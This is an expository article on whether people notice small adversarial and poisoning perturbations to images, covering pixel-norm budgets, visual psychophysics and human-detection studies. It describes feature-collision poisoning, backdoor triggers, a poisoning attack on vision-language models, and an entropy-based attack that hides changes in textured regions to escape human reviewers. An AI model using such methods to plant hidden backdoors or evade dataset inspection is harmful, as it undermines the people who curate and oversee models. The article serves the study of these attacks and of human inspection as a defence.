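# Human perception of small image perturbations and the limits of norm-bounded stealth

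## Perturbation budgets and what it means for an altered image to be stealthy

Small changes to an image can make a trained image model give a wrong answer while a person still sees the same picture. An attacker can alter an image that a trained model is about to classify, or alter images that somebody will later use to train a model. Papers on both kinds of attack usually limit how much the attacker may change each pixel value, often to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and many claim that people will not notice changes within this limit. The claim matters because looking at the images is one of the obvious defences. Whether the limit supports the claim depends on what the number measures and what "notice" means, and papers have been imprecise about both.

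### From pixel values to norms

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. Each number usually has 8 bits, so it can be any whole number from 0 to 255. Photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection used to test classifiers, are usually given to the model at 224 by 224 pixels, so one such image holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Many papers divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. One brightness step is then 1/255, or about 0.0039, and a change written as 8 in one paper may appear as 8/255 or 0.031 in another.

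The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, value by value: δ = x′ − x. For the ImageNet photograph that is a list of 150,528 changes, most of them small, some positive and some negative. To cap it, an attacker or a benchmark has to boil the list down to a single number, and a norm is a rule for doing so. Two norms dominate this literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

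The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it grows with both the number of values that change and the size of each change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, as measured by the chosen norm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that with an L-infinity budget, the attacker cannot modify any individual pixel by more than ε. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) warns that larger values of ε make misclassification more likely but also make the change easier for a human to detect.

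Budgets under the two norms are hard to compare by eye, so the conversion is worth doing once. Suppose every value in the 224 × 224 image moves by exactly 8/255. The L-infinity norm is 8/255, and the L2 norm is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0314 \times 388 \approx 12.2.$$

Conversely, an L2 budget of 3 spread evenly over the image allows a change of 3/388 ≈ 0.0077 per value, or about 2/255. But an attacker could instead use the same budget to turn three black pixels fully white and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

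| Image | Values | Budget | Equivalent when spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 of about 1.7 |
| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | L2 of 0.5 | about 2.3/255 per value |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | L-infinity 4/255 | L2 of about 6.1 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 of about 12.2 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | L2 of 3 | about 2/255 per value |

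A well-known attack changes almost every value in an image by the full budget, such as 8/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this attack, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by the full ε in that direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed for speed under the L-infinity norm rather than to find the smallest sufficient change. Only values near the ends of the scale move less, because the attacker has to clip the result back into the range from 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

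Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small steps work. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn. For larger images, the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε but the output shift grows in proportion to n, so small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

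Neither norm captures where the changes are or what pattern they form. Brightening a whole photograph by 8 steps gives the same L-infinity norm as adding random speckle of plus or minus 8 steps, and the same L2 norm if no pixel values are clipped, though we would expect the two pictures to look different.

### Attacks on a finished model and attacks on its training data

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, without any change to the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker puts altered examples in the training data so that a model later trained on them misbehaves. People have more opportunity to inspect poisoned images, because these sit in a stored dataset that a curator can open at any time, while an adversarial example may pass through a system in a fraction of a second with nobody watching.

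The crudest poisons carry false labels. An attacker who wants a model to misread stop signs can add pictures of stop signs labeled as some other sign, but a reviewer who reads the labels will reject them without examining the pixels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Hide and Seek* that conventional poisoning of this sort does not assume stealthy training samples, because the labels are visibly wrong. A clean-label poison has a label or caption that matches what a person sees in the image, so any harm must come from the pixels, and a human reviewer has to rely mainly on whether the perturbation is visible.

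Feature collision is one way to make a correctly labelled image do harm. Before a neural network settles on an answer, it turns the image into a list of numbers, its internal representation or features, written f(x). The attacker takes a base image b, say a photograph of a dog with the label "dog", and a target image t, say a photograph of a cat, and looks for an altered image x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \|f(x') - f(t)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

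x′ should still look like the dog to a person, but its features inside the model resemble the cat's. A model trained on x′ with the label "dog" learns to associate that label with the cat's region of feature space, and may then classify the cat as a dog. Shadowcast, a poisoning attack on vision-language models (models that take images and text as input and output text), uses the same idea.

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a poisoned model produce an output chosen by the attacker. The model behaves normally on ordinary images, which makes the backdoor hard to find by testing. The trigger can be any pattern the model can learn. Liu and colleagues rebuilt attacks whose triggers include a black-and-white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of the picture, a cartoon figure blended faintly over the whole image, and a slight elastic warping. Stealth has to be judged both for the poisoned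 images in the training set and for the image that carries the trigger at test time. One of the rebuilt attacks, Hidden Trigger, keeps the trigger out of the training set. Its poisons are clean-label images with added noise, and the trigger patch appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor.

### Where the limits came from, and how 8/255 became the default

The original argument for capping the change to each pixel was based on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every change is too small for the sensor or file format to record. Their famous example, in which a perturbation made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, fits this argument. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues observe in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer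 Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the perturbation is smaller than one brightness step and that a standard 8-bit PNG file could not store it. The panda perturbation is certainly invisible, but a budget of 8/255 is more than eight times as large, so the precision argument does not cover it.

Researchers have kept using norms mostly because they are convenient. Keeping a perturbation inside an L-infinity budget takes one clipping operation per value, and a precise budget gives attackers and defenders a well-defined problem. Carlini and colleagues defend pixel norms on those grounds, while calling the resulting model of the attacker "highly limited". They argue that a defence that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. This is a good reason to study norm-bounded changes, but it has no bearing on whether people can see them. In *Popular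 Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe the common distance measures as largely a matter of "mathematical convenience". They surveyed the literature and found little justification for these measures beyond precedent.

A budget of 8 became standard largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In it, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a classifier to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Their passage on the CIFAR-10 experiments gives no perceptual reason for the value. Elsewhere they call the L-infinity limit a "natural notion" and leave fuller measures of perceptual similarity to future research. They also released the setup as a public challenge, and it became common practice to test new attacks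 on their network. This probably spread the budget, since results are only comparable at the same ε. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used "ε = 0.031", which is 8/255 rounded, in its example of how to state a robustness claim.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack, then standardized the budgets at 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet pictures. Its thresholds come from earlier literature, and its stated criterion is that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget. That is a much weaker condition than invisibility. Elsayed and colleagues worked at ε = 32 because people would notice the perturbation but, given enough time, still name the animal correctly. The two conditions are easy to confuse, and Croce and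 colleagues do so in passing when they distinguish ordinary image corruptions from norm-bounded perturbations by calling the corruptions "not imperceptible".

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, call the default budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 unrealistically strong. They trained a simple detector on the frequency content of images, and one version of it missed none of the images from RobustBench's standard attack at that budget. The same detector missed 53% and 43% of the images from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, respectively, two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. These results can't settle whether a person would notice the changes, because software can detect regularities that no person would see. But they do show that an image can stay within the budget and still be detected.

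### Invisible beside the original, or unremarkable alone

Stealth has two meanings, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing them up. The change can be invisible to a person who compares the altered image with the original, or the altered image can look unremarkable to a person who sees it alone. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make a similar distinction between an "indistinguishable perturbation" and a "non-suspicious input". Liu and colleagues speak of invisibility and "visual benignness".

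If people can't see an alteration when the image is beside its ordinary-looking original, the altered image will also look ordinary alone. But an image can look ordinary alone and still differ visibly from its original. For example, adding a warm colour filter to a photograph makes an obvious difference side by side and would exceed any of the budgets in the table above, yet the result looks like an ordinary filtered photograph when seen alone. A norm measures distance from the original, so it is at most a guide to whether people would notice the change in a side-by-side comparison. If people will only ever see the altered image alone, a perturbation with a large norm can still go unnoticed.

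Stealth matters only when someone who would object to the alteration is looking, so sometimes an attacker needs neither kind. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and distorts the video to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to stay up, so they tolerate odd cropping or an added border as long as they can follow the fight.

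How much that person can see depends on what they have to compare with, and Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of inspector on this basis:

- An inspector who has the original can put the two images side by side. This is the strongest position, and the owner of a dataset may be in it when checking a copy for tampering.
- An inspector who has similar clean images knows what the dataset normally looks like, including its usual blur and compression, but lacks the original of the suspect picture.
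- An inspector with no reference has only general experience of what pictures look like. Liu and colleagues have in mind novice users who download other people's models.

The inspector who judges the images side by side is doing paired viewing, while the other two are doing single-image viewing. When an attack paper prints the original next to the altered version, readers can view them as a pair, regardless of the conditions in which the attack would run.

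Measuring how well observers detect altered images requires both the hit rate, which is the share of altered images they flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered images they flag. The hit rate alone can mislead, since someone who flags everything scores 100%. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, observers with a few clean images for reference flagged 62.2% of altered images on average, while observers with no reference flagged 67.9%. But the false-alarm rate was also higher without a reference, at 23.7% compared with 12.5%, so the gap between the two rates was smaller, at about 44 points instead of 50. The observers without a reference were quicker to call any picture suspicious and somewhat worse at telling altered images from unaltered ones.

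## What the eye can detect, and why fine noise is hard to see

Whether observers flag an altered image depends first on whether they can see the change. Pixel values are a poor measure of visibility because viewers see light from a screen. We therefore have to convert the perturbation into differences in light, then consider how fine its pattern is and what else is in the same part of the image.

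### Brightness and Weber's law

Luminance is the amount of light that reaches the viewer from a part of the screen, weighted by how strongly the eye responds to each wavelength. The just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that an average observer detects under given viewing conditions. According to Weber's law, the JND for luminance is a roughly constant fraction of the background luminance. A common rule of thumb is about 1% for a large patch with a clear edge on a reasonably bright screen.

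Screens do not produce luminance in proportion to pixel values. A typical display raises the value v to a power, known as gamma, of about 2.2:

$$L = L_{\text{white}} \times \left(\frac{v}{255}\right)^{2.2}$$

Take a flat area of mid-grey, with the value 128, and brighten a square inside it by 8 levels. The luminance of the square changes by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{136}{128}\right)^{2.2} \approx 1.14.$$

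That is an increase of 14%, far above a threshold near 1%. Even a single level, from 128 to 129, adds 1.7%. Anyone with normal sight should notice the square, so a change of 8/255 is not inherently too small to see.

| Starting value | Luminance, as a share of white | Increase from adding 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1% | 63% |
| 64 | 5% | 30% |
| 128 | 22% | 14% |
| 192 | 54% | 9% |
| 224 | 75% | 8% |

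A perturbation of fixed size is probably easier to see in shadows than in highlights, but by less than the last column of the table suggests, because Weber's law breaks down in dim light. In *Internal noise sources limiting contrast sensitivity*, the contrast sensitivity of four observers rose with luminance before it levelled off. For fine patterns in dim light, sensitivity grew roughly with the square root of the luminance, so a pattern with a quarter of the light needed about twice the contrast to be seen.

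### Fine patterns, viewing distance and zoom

A perturbation usually varies from pixel to pixel. Attacks such as the fast gradient sign method push neighbouring pixels in different directions, and the eye is much worse at seeing differences that alternate over a tiny distance than at seeing a uniform square.

Vision scientists describe the fineness of a pattern by its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. At a distance of 60 cm, one degree covers about 1 cm of screen. They show an observer striped patterns and find the lowest contrast at which the stripes are visible. The reciprocal of that threshold is the contrast sensitivity, and its curve over spatial frequency is the contrast sensitivity function. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* describes the shape as roughly an upside-down U. People see medium-sized stripes best and need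 more contrast to see very broad or very fine ones.

Engineers use simple formulas for this curve. One that appears in *Quality Index for Stereoscopic Images by Separately Evaluating Adding and Subtracting* gives the relative sensitivity at ω cycles per degree as

$$H(\omega) = (0.31 + 0.69\,\omega)\,e^{-0.29\,\omega}.$$

It peaks at about 3 cycles per degree, with a value close to 1.

Where pixel noise falls on this curve depends on the screen and the viewing distance. On an ordinary desktop screen with 96 pixels per inch, each pixel is 0.265 mm wide. At 60 cm, one degree covers 10.5 mm, or about 40 pixels. The finest stripes the screen can show alternate every pixel, so each cycle takes two pixels and the stripes fall at 20 cycles per degree. By the formula, sensitivity there is about 4% of the peak. If the viewer enlarges the image twofold, each image pixel covers two screen pixels in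 each direction, and the same stripes fall at 10 cycles per degree. Sensitivity there is 40% of the peak, more than nine times higher. Leaning in to 30 cm has much the same effect.

Stripes that differ from a mid-gray of 128 by 8 levels alternate between 120 and 136. Their contrast, defined as the difference between the highest and lowest luminance divided by their sum, is about 14%. Suppose the observer's contrast threshold at the peak of the curve is 1%.

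| Enlargement | Finest stripes (cycles per degree) | Relative sensitivity | Threshold contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 0.04 | 23% |
| 2 times | 10 | 0.40 | 2.5% |
| 4 times | 5 | 0.88 | 1.1% |
| 7 times | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0% |

At normal size the stripes' contrast is below the threshold, and at twofold enlargement it is more than five times the threshold. The first result is fragile, because an observer with a threshold of 0.5% at peak sensitivity would need only 12% contrast at 20 cycles per degree and could just see the stripes without zooming.

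The last row matters for the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10. On the desktop screen such a picture is 8.5 mm wide, so people normally enlarge it. Enlarging it seven times, to 6 cm, moves the finest pixel pattern to the frequencies that people see best. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is 6 cm wide without enlargement. The visibility of noise with the same ε can therefore be quite different in the two collections.

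Random speckle contains a range of frequencies, not only the finest. If every pixel's change is independent of its neighbours', the noise energy spreads evenly over the available frequencies, and about a fifth of it lies below 10 cycles per degree on our screen. After a smooth twofold enlargement, nearly four fifths does. In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk showed 13 observers greyscale images with and without added noise, and adjusted the amount of noise to find each observer's threshold. Observers could detect noise restricted to 5–10 cycles per degree at a lower energy than unfiltered noise, but needed a higher energy to detect noise at 10–20 cycles per degree.

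People can see patterns finer than 20 cycles per degree when the contrast is high. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, mounted a screen on rails and slid it towards or away from 18 observers to find the point where they stopped seeing fine, high-contrast patterns. The mean limit was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, and some observers reached 120 pixels per degree. The familiar limit of 60 pixels per degree, which comes from the 20/20 line of the optician's chart, is too low for many people. Pixel noise on a desktop screen is well within what the eye can resolve, and people miss it only when its contrast is too low.

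The observers could resolve up to 94 pixels per degree when they looked straight at the pattern. The limit was 2.3 times lower, about 41 pixels per degree, when the pattern was 10 degrees from the point of gaze. A person who glances at the middle of a large picture may therefore miss fine noise in its corners.

### Masking by texture

The calculations above assume a plain background. Patterns are harder to see on a textured or high-contrast background. This effect, called masking, explains much of why the same noise is more visible in some photographs than in others.

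Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017), in *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*, cut 1,204 greyscale photographs into millions of small patches and sorted them by luminance, contrast, and similarity to a faint striped target. Three observers then saw one patch at a time and said whether it contained the target. The target strength needed for 69% correct answers rose roughly linearly with each property. In other words, Weber's law holds for the background's contrast and similarity to the target as well as its luminance.

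Their explanation starts from a simple detector that compares each patch with a template of the target and computes how well the two match. A patch without the target still matches a little by accident, since a few twigs may happen to line up with the stripes. These accidental matches vary more when the background has high contrast or resembles the target, and the target has to stand out from that variation. The detector's threshold equals the standard deviation σ of the accidental matches. For backgrounds of luminance L, contrast C and similarity S, Sebastian and colleagues found that

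$$\sigma(L,C,S) = k_0\,(L+k_L)(C+k_C)(S+k_S)$$

accounts for 99.6% of the variation in σ across their patches, where the k's are fitted constants. People needed a target about 2.8 times as strong as the detector did, but their thresholds rose in much the same way. On this account masking is no defect of the eye. Any observer who has to find a faint pattern in a busy scene will face the same problem.

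Texture hides noise best when the two have about the same scale. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* uses filtered noise to show that a coarse pattern is harder to see on a coarse background than on a fine one. Gravel can therefore hide pixel noise that would be visible on soft shading, however strong the shading is.

Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers found noise most easily on a uniform grey image, and every photograph raised the threshold. Several said they had searched for the spot where the noise was easiest to see. To test this account, the researchers measured the standard deviation of the pixel values in every small square (about 9 × 9 pixels) of the noisy region and kept only the lowest. This value correlated at 0.95 with the noise threshold. Doubling it raised the threshold by a factor of about 1.7, but by only 1.4 for the finest noise. Few of their photographs were heavily textured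 throughout, so the slope is less certain for such images. The result still suggests that a perturbation of uniform strength is about as visible as it is in the plainest part of the picture, so a large hedge does little to hide noise in a photograph that also contains a patch of clear sky.

How well a region hides noise depends on how regular its structure is, as well as on its contrast. A sharp edge between two flat colours has high contrast but hides noise poorly. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Pattern Masking Estimation in Image with Structural Uncertainty*, point out that models based only on contrast set the visibility threshold too high at edges and too low in texture. They attribute this to people being sensitive to changes in regions with a regular structure and insensitive to changes in disorderly ones. This is plausibly because viewers know what a straight edge should look like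 but not where each blade of grass should be.

Image-coding engineers build such findings into JND models, which estimate for each part of a picture how large an error can be before people see it. The contrast term in *Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Color Sensitivity* is

$$CM = 0.115 \times \frac{16\,c^{2.4}}{c^2 + 26^2},$$

where c measures the local variation of the pixel values. Raising c from 10 to 50 multiplies the threshold by nearly 12, while doubling it again to 100 adds only 57%. The curve flattens because, according to the same work, a straight line overestimates what high-contrast regions can hide. Sebastian and colleagues did find nearly straight lines, but they left out patches with very high contrast.

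Sky, skin and flat illustration reveal noise for slightly different reasons. Clear sky has almost no variation. Skin has shading, but it is broad and smooth, so it shares few frequencies with pixel noise. A flat illustration combines areas of exactly one colour with clean outlines, and neither masks much noise, which fits artists' complaints about noise on flat colour. Foliage hides noise better because it has strong contrast at a fine scale and no regular pattern in which a viewer could notice a change.

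### An attack that hides in busy regions

An attacker can exploit masking by leaving the plain regions alone. The Entropy-based Iterative Method does this with a small change to the basic iterative method, an attack that applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly in small steps. It first computes the entropy of the grey values around each pixel,

$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where p_k is the share of neighbouring pixels that fall in the k-th band of grey. The attack then changes only pixels whose surroundings have an entropy above 4.2. If the unit is bits, as is usual, that takes at least 19 different grey levels in the neighbourhood. A clean edge between two flat colours has at most 1 bit, so the attack leaves it untouched, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues say about edges.

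In the paper that introduced the entropy-based attack, 35 people compared original photographs with altered ones. Eighty ImageNet photographs were each altered with this attack and, separately, with an ordinary one, until a classifier gave a chosen wrong answer with 99% confidence. Participants saw two images side by side for five seconds and said whether they were identical or different. Each pair showed an original next to either a copy of itself or one of its two altered versions. On average, participants called the ordinary attack's images identical to the originals less than half the time and the entropy-based attack's images identical more than half the time, a very large difference (2.3 standard deviations). They almost always recognised truly identical pairs.

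This is good evidence that placement matters, because the observers had the original in front of them and still missed many of the changes. However, participants called an original and its entropy-based version identical significantly less often than they did two identical images. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that people do not perceive the entropy-based images as different from the originals. The experiment also provides little evidence about a budget of 8/255, since neither attack had an effective cap on the change to a pixel. Confining the attack to fewer pixels forces it to change each of them more, so the less visible perturbation can have the larger L-infinity norm.

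### Fine variation in colour

The changes discussed so far are in luminance. An attack can also move a pixel's red, green and blue values in different directions, so that its colour shifts more than its brightness.

On a standard screen, green supplies about 72% of the luminance of white, red 21% and blue 7%. Adding 8 levels to all three channels of a mid-grey pixel raises its luminance by 14%. Adding 8 to green alone raises it by 10%, red alone by 3% and blue alone by 1%. All four changes have an L-infinity norm of 8/255. If an attack picks the sign of the change in each channel at random, the typical luminance contrast of the noise falls from about 14% to 10%, and the rest of the perturbation becomes fine variation in colour.

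People are relatively poor at seeing fine variations in colour. Research reviewed in *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) established that, for patterns that vary in colour at constant luminance, sensitivity is highest for broad patterns and falls as they get finer. The paper combines 18 sets of measurements into one model of contrast sensitivity for both colour and brightness. JPEG and most video formats have long relied on this weakness, usually storing colour at half the resolution of brightness.

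In the sliding-screen experiment, the limit for yellow-violet patterns was 53 pixels per degree, a little over half the limit for black and white, which fits the practice of halving. But the limit for red-green patterns was 89, almost as high as for black and white. The experimenters did not adjust the colours to each observer's own balance of red and green, so slight luminance contrast may have helped some observers. The patterns were also high in contrast, and a pattern that people can just resolve at full strength may be invisible at the strength of a typical perturbation. The safest conclusion is that fine blue-yellow noise is hard to see and fine red-green noise is less well hidden than engineers have tended to assume.

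### Judging without the original

A reviewer who lacks the original image must both see the perturbation and recognise that it does not belong in the picture.

Memory is a weak substitute for the missing image. *The Sensory Components of High-Capacity Iconic Memory and Visual Working Memory* distinguishes a detailed visual memory that lasts a few hundred milliseconds from a working memory that lasts many seconds but holds very little. Viewers rely partly on memory even when they see both images, because they have to look from one to the other. If the two images alternate in the same place with a brief blank between them, people often miss large changes, such as an object that disappears. They may need ten seconds or more to find one, according to *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*. The blank hides the sudden flash that would otherwise draw attention to the change.

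Memory for contrast itself lasts better. *Long-term memory for spatial frequency* cites several experiments in which people retained the contrast or fineness of a pattern for 1 to 30 seconds. However, *The influence of spatial pattern on visual short-term memory for contrast* found that performance with noise patterns got worse as the delay grew. In a similar experiment by Lee and Harris, which the same paper cites, the remembered contrast did not shift on average as the delay grew. This may reconcile the two findings, because it suggests that the memory becomes less precise without becoming biased.

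Seeing the original helps an observer detect some kinds of change more than others. Brightening a whole photograph by 8 levels adds 14% to the luminance of its mid-greys, yet a person who sees only the result has no boundary to notice and would take it for a slightly longer exposure. Noise is easier to recognise without the original because people know what it looks like. *A psychophysical performance-based approach to the quality assessment of image processing algorithms* (Baker, Summers and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which three observers looked at two different photographs in quick succession and picked the one with added noise. When one observer did the same task in a pilot run with two copies of the same photograph, the thresholds were only 1.8 decibels, or about 19%, lower. One person's results are weak evidence, and the observers knew that one image in every pair was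 noisy. But the comparison suggests that withholding the original does much less to hide noise than to hide a change in brightness or colour.

The observers in most of these experiments also knew what to look for. Sebastian and colleagues criticise earlier work for letting people compare the same image with and without the target, which people can seldom do in everyday life. Their own observers could not make this comparison, and they did just as well when the background and the strength of the target changed unpredictably from trial to trial. However, they knew the target's shape and where it would appear, unlike someone who opens an image with no particular suspicion.

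### Screens, scaling and compression

Most papers on attacks give an exact ε but don't describe the screen, even though the same file can produce quite different light on two screens. With a gamma of 1.8 instead of 2.2, the step from 128 to 136 adds 11.5% to the luminance, and with a gamma of 2.4 it adds 15.7%. Reflected room light has a larger effect in dark areas. If the glass reflects light equal to 1% of the screen's white, a step of 8 levels from a value of 32 adds 32% instead of 63%, while the step at mid-grey barely changes. Sensitivity to fine patterns is also lower on a dim screen and falls with the viewer's age. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues list glare from a brighter surround and focusing errors at short distances as other causes of reduced sensitivity, so moving closer to the screen does not help quite as much as the simple calculation implies.

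Phones have much denser screens. At 460 pixels per inch and a distance of 30 cm, there are about 95 pixels per degree, so the finest stripes are at the edge of what the average observer in the sliding-screen experiment could resolve. But a 224-pixel photograph would then be only 12 mm wide, and the phone's software will normally enlarge it. Visibility depends on the number of image pixels per degree, which depends on the app and how far the user zooms in as much as on the hardware.

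Shrinking an image makes pixel noise harder to see, so thumbnails are a poor place to look for it. Halving the width and height by averaging replaces each block of four pixels with their mean. If the changes to the four pixels are independent and each is plus or minus 8 levels, the typical change after averaging is 4 levels. At a quarter of the original width and height, it is 2. Real perturbations are not fully independent from pixel to pixel, so more of them may survive.

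Compression can remove part of a perturbation and hide some of what remains. Storing colour at half resolution averages away much of the fine colour mottling, and heavy JPEG compression also discards fine brightness detail. JPEG compression leaves errors in the clean images too, and these help hide added noise. VIPLab's *Masking of Gaussian Noise in Color Images* (2025) reports more than 10,000 judgements in which people chose the noisier of two colour patches. The noisier the patches were to begin with, the larger the difference people needed. Froehlich's *Content Aware Quantization* (2014) applies the same effect to video, proposing that camera footage be stored with fewer brightness levels where sensor noise and scene texture would hide the steps between them. A grainy photograph taken at night can therefore hide a perturbation that would be obvious in a clean digital drawing.

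## Experiments on whether people notice norm-bounded perturbations

By the estimates above, a change of 8/255 is close to the limit of what people can see. An observer might miss it in gravel but spot it immediately in an enlarged patch of sky. These estimates don't account for attention, patience or willingness to guess, so several research groups have altered images by known amounts and asked people to identify the altered ones.

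### Bird photographs at five strengths

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people through the online platform Prolific to judge whether images were perturbed. They resized photographs from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, to 224 × 224 pixels and attacked a bird classifier with perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Each participant judged ten photographs in their original form and at all four budgets, for a total of 50 images.

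Participants nearly always missed the smallest changes. They flagged most of the images at 4/255 and above, and over 80% of those at 8/255. With 3,300 judgements at each strength, chance can't explain much of that rise. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that examples at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful attacks.

Their measurements of the classifiers make the small budgets look more worrying. An ordinary network that named 73.7% of the unaltered test birds correctly got only 0.15% right under attack at 1/255, so an attacker facing an undefended classifier has no reason to approach 8/255. A network trained to resist attack still named 27.8% of the birds correctly at 1/255 and 4.6% at 8/255, so the attacker had to use perturbations in the visible range to defeat it almost completely.

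The design probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. Before the test, participants saw an original beside a version at 8/255, then another original beside a version at 1/255, so they knew what the noise looked like. Four in five test images were altered. Each bird appeared five times, so participants could compare versions from memory, although the task nominally showed one image at a time.

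A hit rate of 80% also means little unless we know how often the same people flagged the original images. Their false-alarm rate was probably low, because they flagged almost none of the images perturbed at 1/255. How much a low rate matters has to be calculated, both here and for the other experiments.

### Separating sensitivity from readiness to say yes

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in perception research, combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one measure of how well people can tell two kinds of image apart, regardless of how readily they say yes.

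The theory assumes that each picture gives the observer an impression of some strength, in this case of how noisy it looks. Impressions vary, because some unaltered photographs are grainy and because attention drifts. In the simplest version, the impressions from unaltered images follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those from altered images have the same spread but a mean of d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The observer flags every picture whose impression exceeds a cut-off k. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

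$$F = 1-\Phi(k), \qquad H = 1-\Phi(k-d').$$

Eliminating k gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where z is the inverse of Φ. A d′ of 0 means that the observer flags altered and unaltered images equally often. An observer who puts the cut-off halfway between the two means judges 69% of images correctly when d′ is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 93% when it is 3.

For the bird photographs at 8/255, a hit rate of 80% would give a d′ of 2.1 if the false-alarm rate were 10%, or 1.7 if it were 20%. Either way, participants could tell these images from the originals fairly well but far from perfectly.

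### Twenty attacks and three kinds of inspector

Liu and colleagues covered many more attacks, rebuilding 20 in 23 settings and running them on six image collections. They had computer science students at three institutions inspect the results, choosing this group because it resembles the administrators and machine-learning users who might check a dataset. The students returned 1,526 questionnaires, each with 20 images or pairs, and made 30,369 judgements in total.

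One set of questionnaires put each altered image beside its original and asked whether the two looked identical. As a check, a tenth of the pairs were identical. Another set showed three clean images from the same collection at the top of the page, then asked whether each test image looked benign or suspicious. The rest asked the same question without reference images. Participants took a median of 91 seconds to judge 20 pairs, or under five seconds a pair, and 66 seconds to judge 20 single images with references.

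Liu and colleagues first tried to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They gave up because the workers reported a difference in about half the pairs, whether the two images were identical or completely unrelated. Redgrave and Czajka also recruited online, but their participants' hit rate rose steeply with ε, which could not happen if they were answering at random.

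The noise-based evasion attacks in the table are nine attacks that target trained models by making small changes across the whole image. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates, using the overall false-alarm rate in each row.

| What the inspector had | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | d′ | Noise-based evasion attacks flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.23% | 2.3 | 62.0% | 1.9 |
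| Similar clean images | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.5 | 49.4% | 1.1 |
| No reference | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.2 | at most about 61% | at most 1.0 |

Liu and colleagues reject the claim that people who don't know the dataset are likely to miss altered images, because students without a reference caught more of them than students who had clean examples. Hit rates alone support this, but the students without a reference were also less cautious. If their false-alarm rate had matched the other group's 12.46%, a d′ of 1.2 implies that they would have flagged about 51% of the altered images.

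This correction is itself uncertain because the published rates are averages over very different images. The false-alarm rate for unaltered ImageNet photographs was below 5.5% in all three experiments. For MNIST-M, a collection of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, it was 30.3% with clean reference images and 48.8% without. Averaging over such collections distorts d′. Suppose half the images came from each collection, the false-alarm rate was 5% for ImageNet and as reported for MNIST-M, and observers' true d′ was always 1.5. Pooling their answers would give a d′ of about 1.3 with reference images and 1.1 without, even though their sensitivity never changed. This effect may explain some of the gap between 1.5 and 1.2 in the table. The evidence that people are worse at telling altered images from unaltered ones without reference images is therefore only suggestive, and the effect could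 be small for ordinary photographs.

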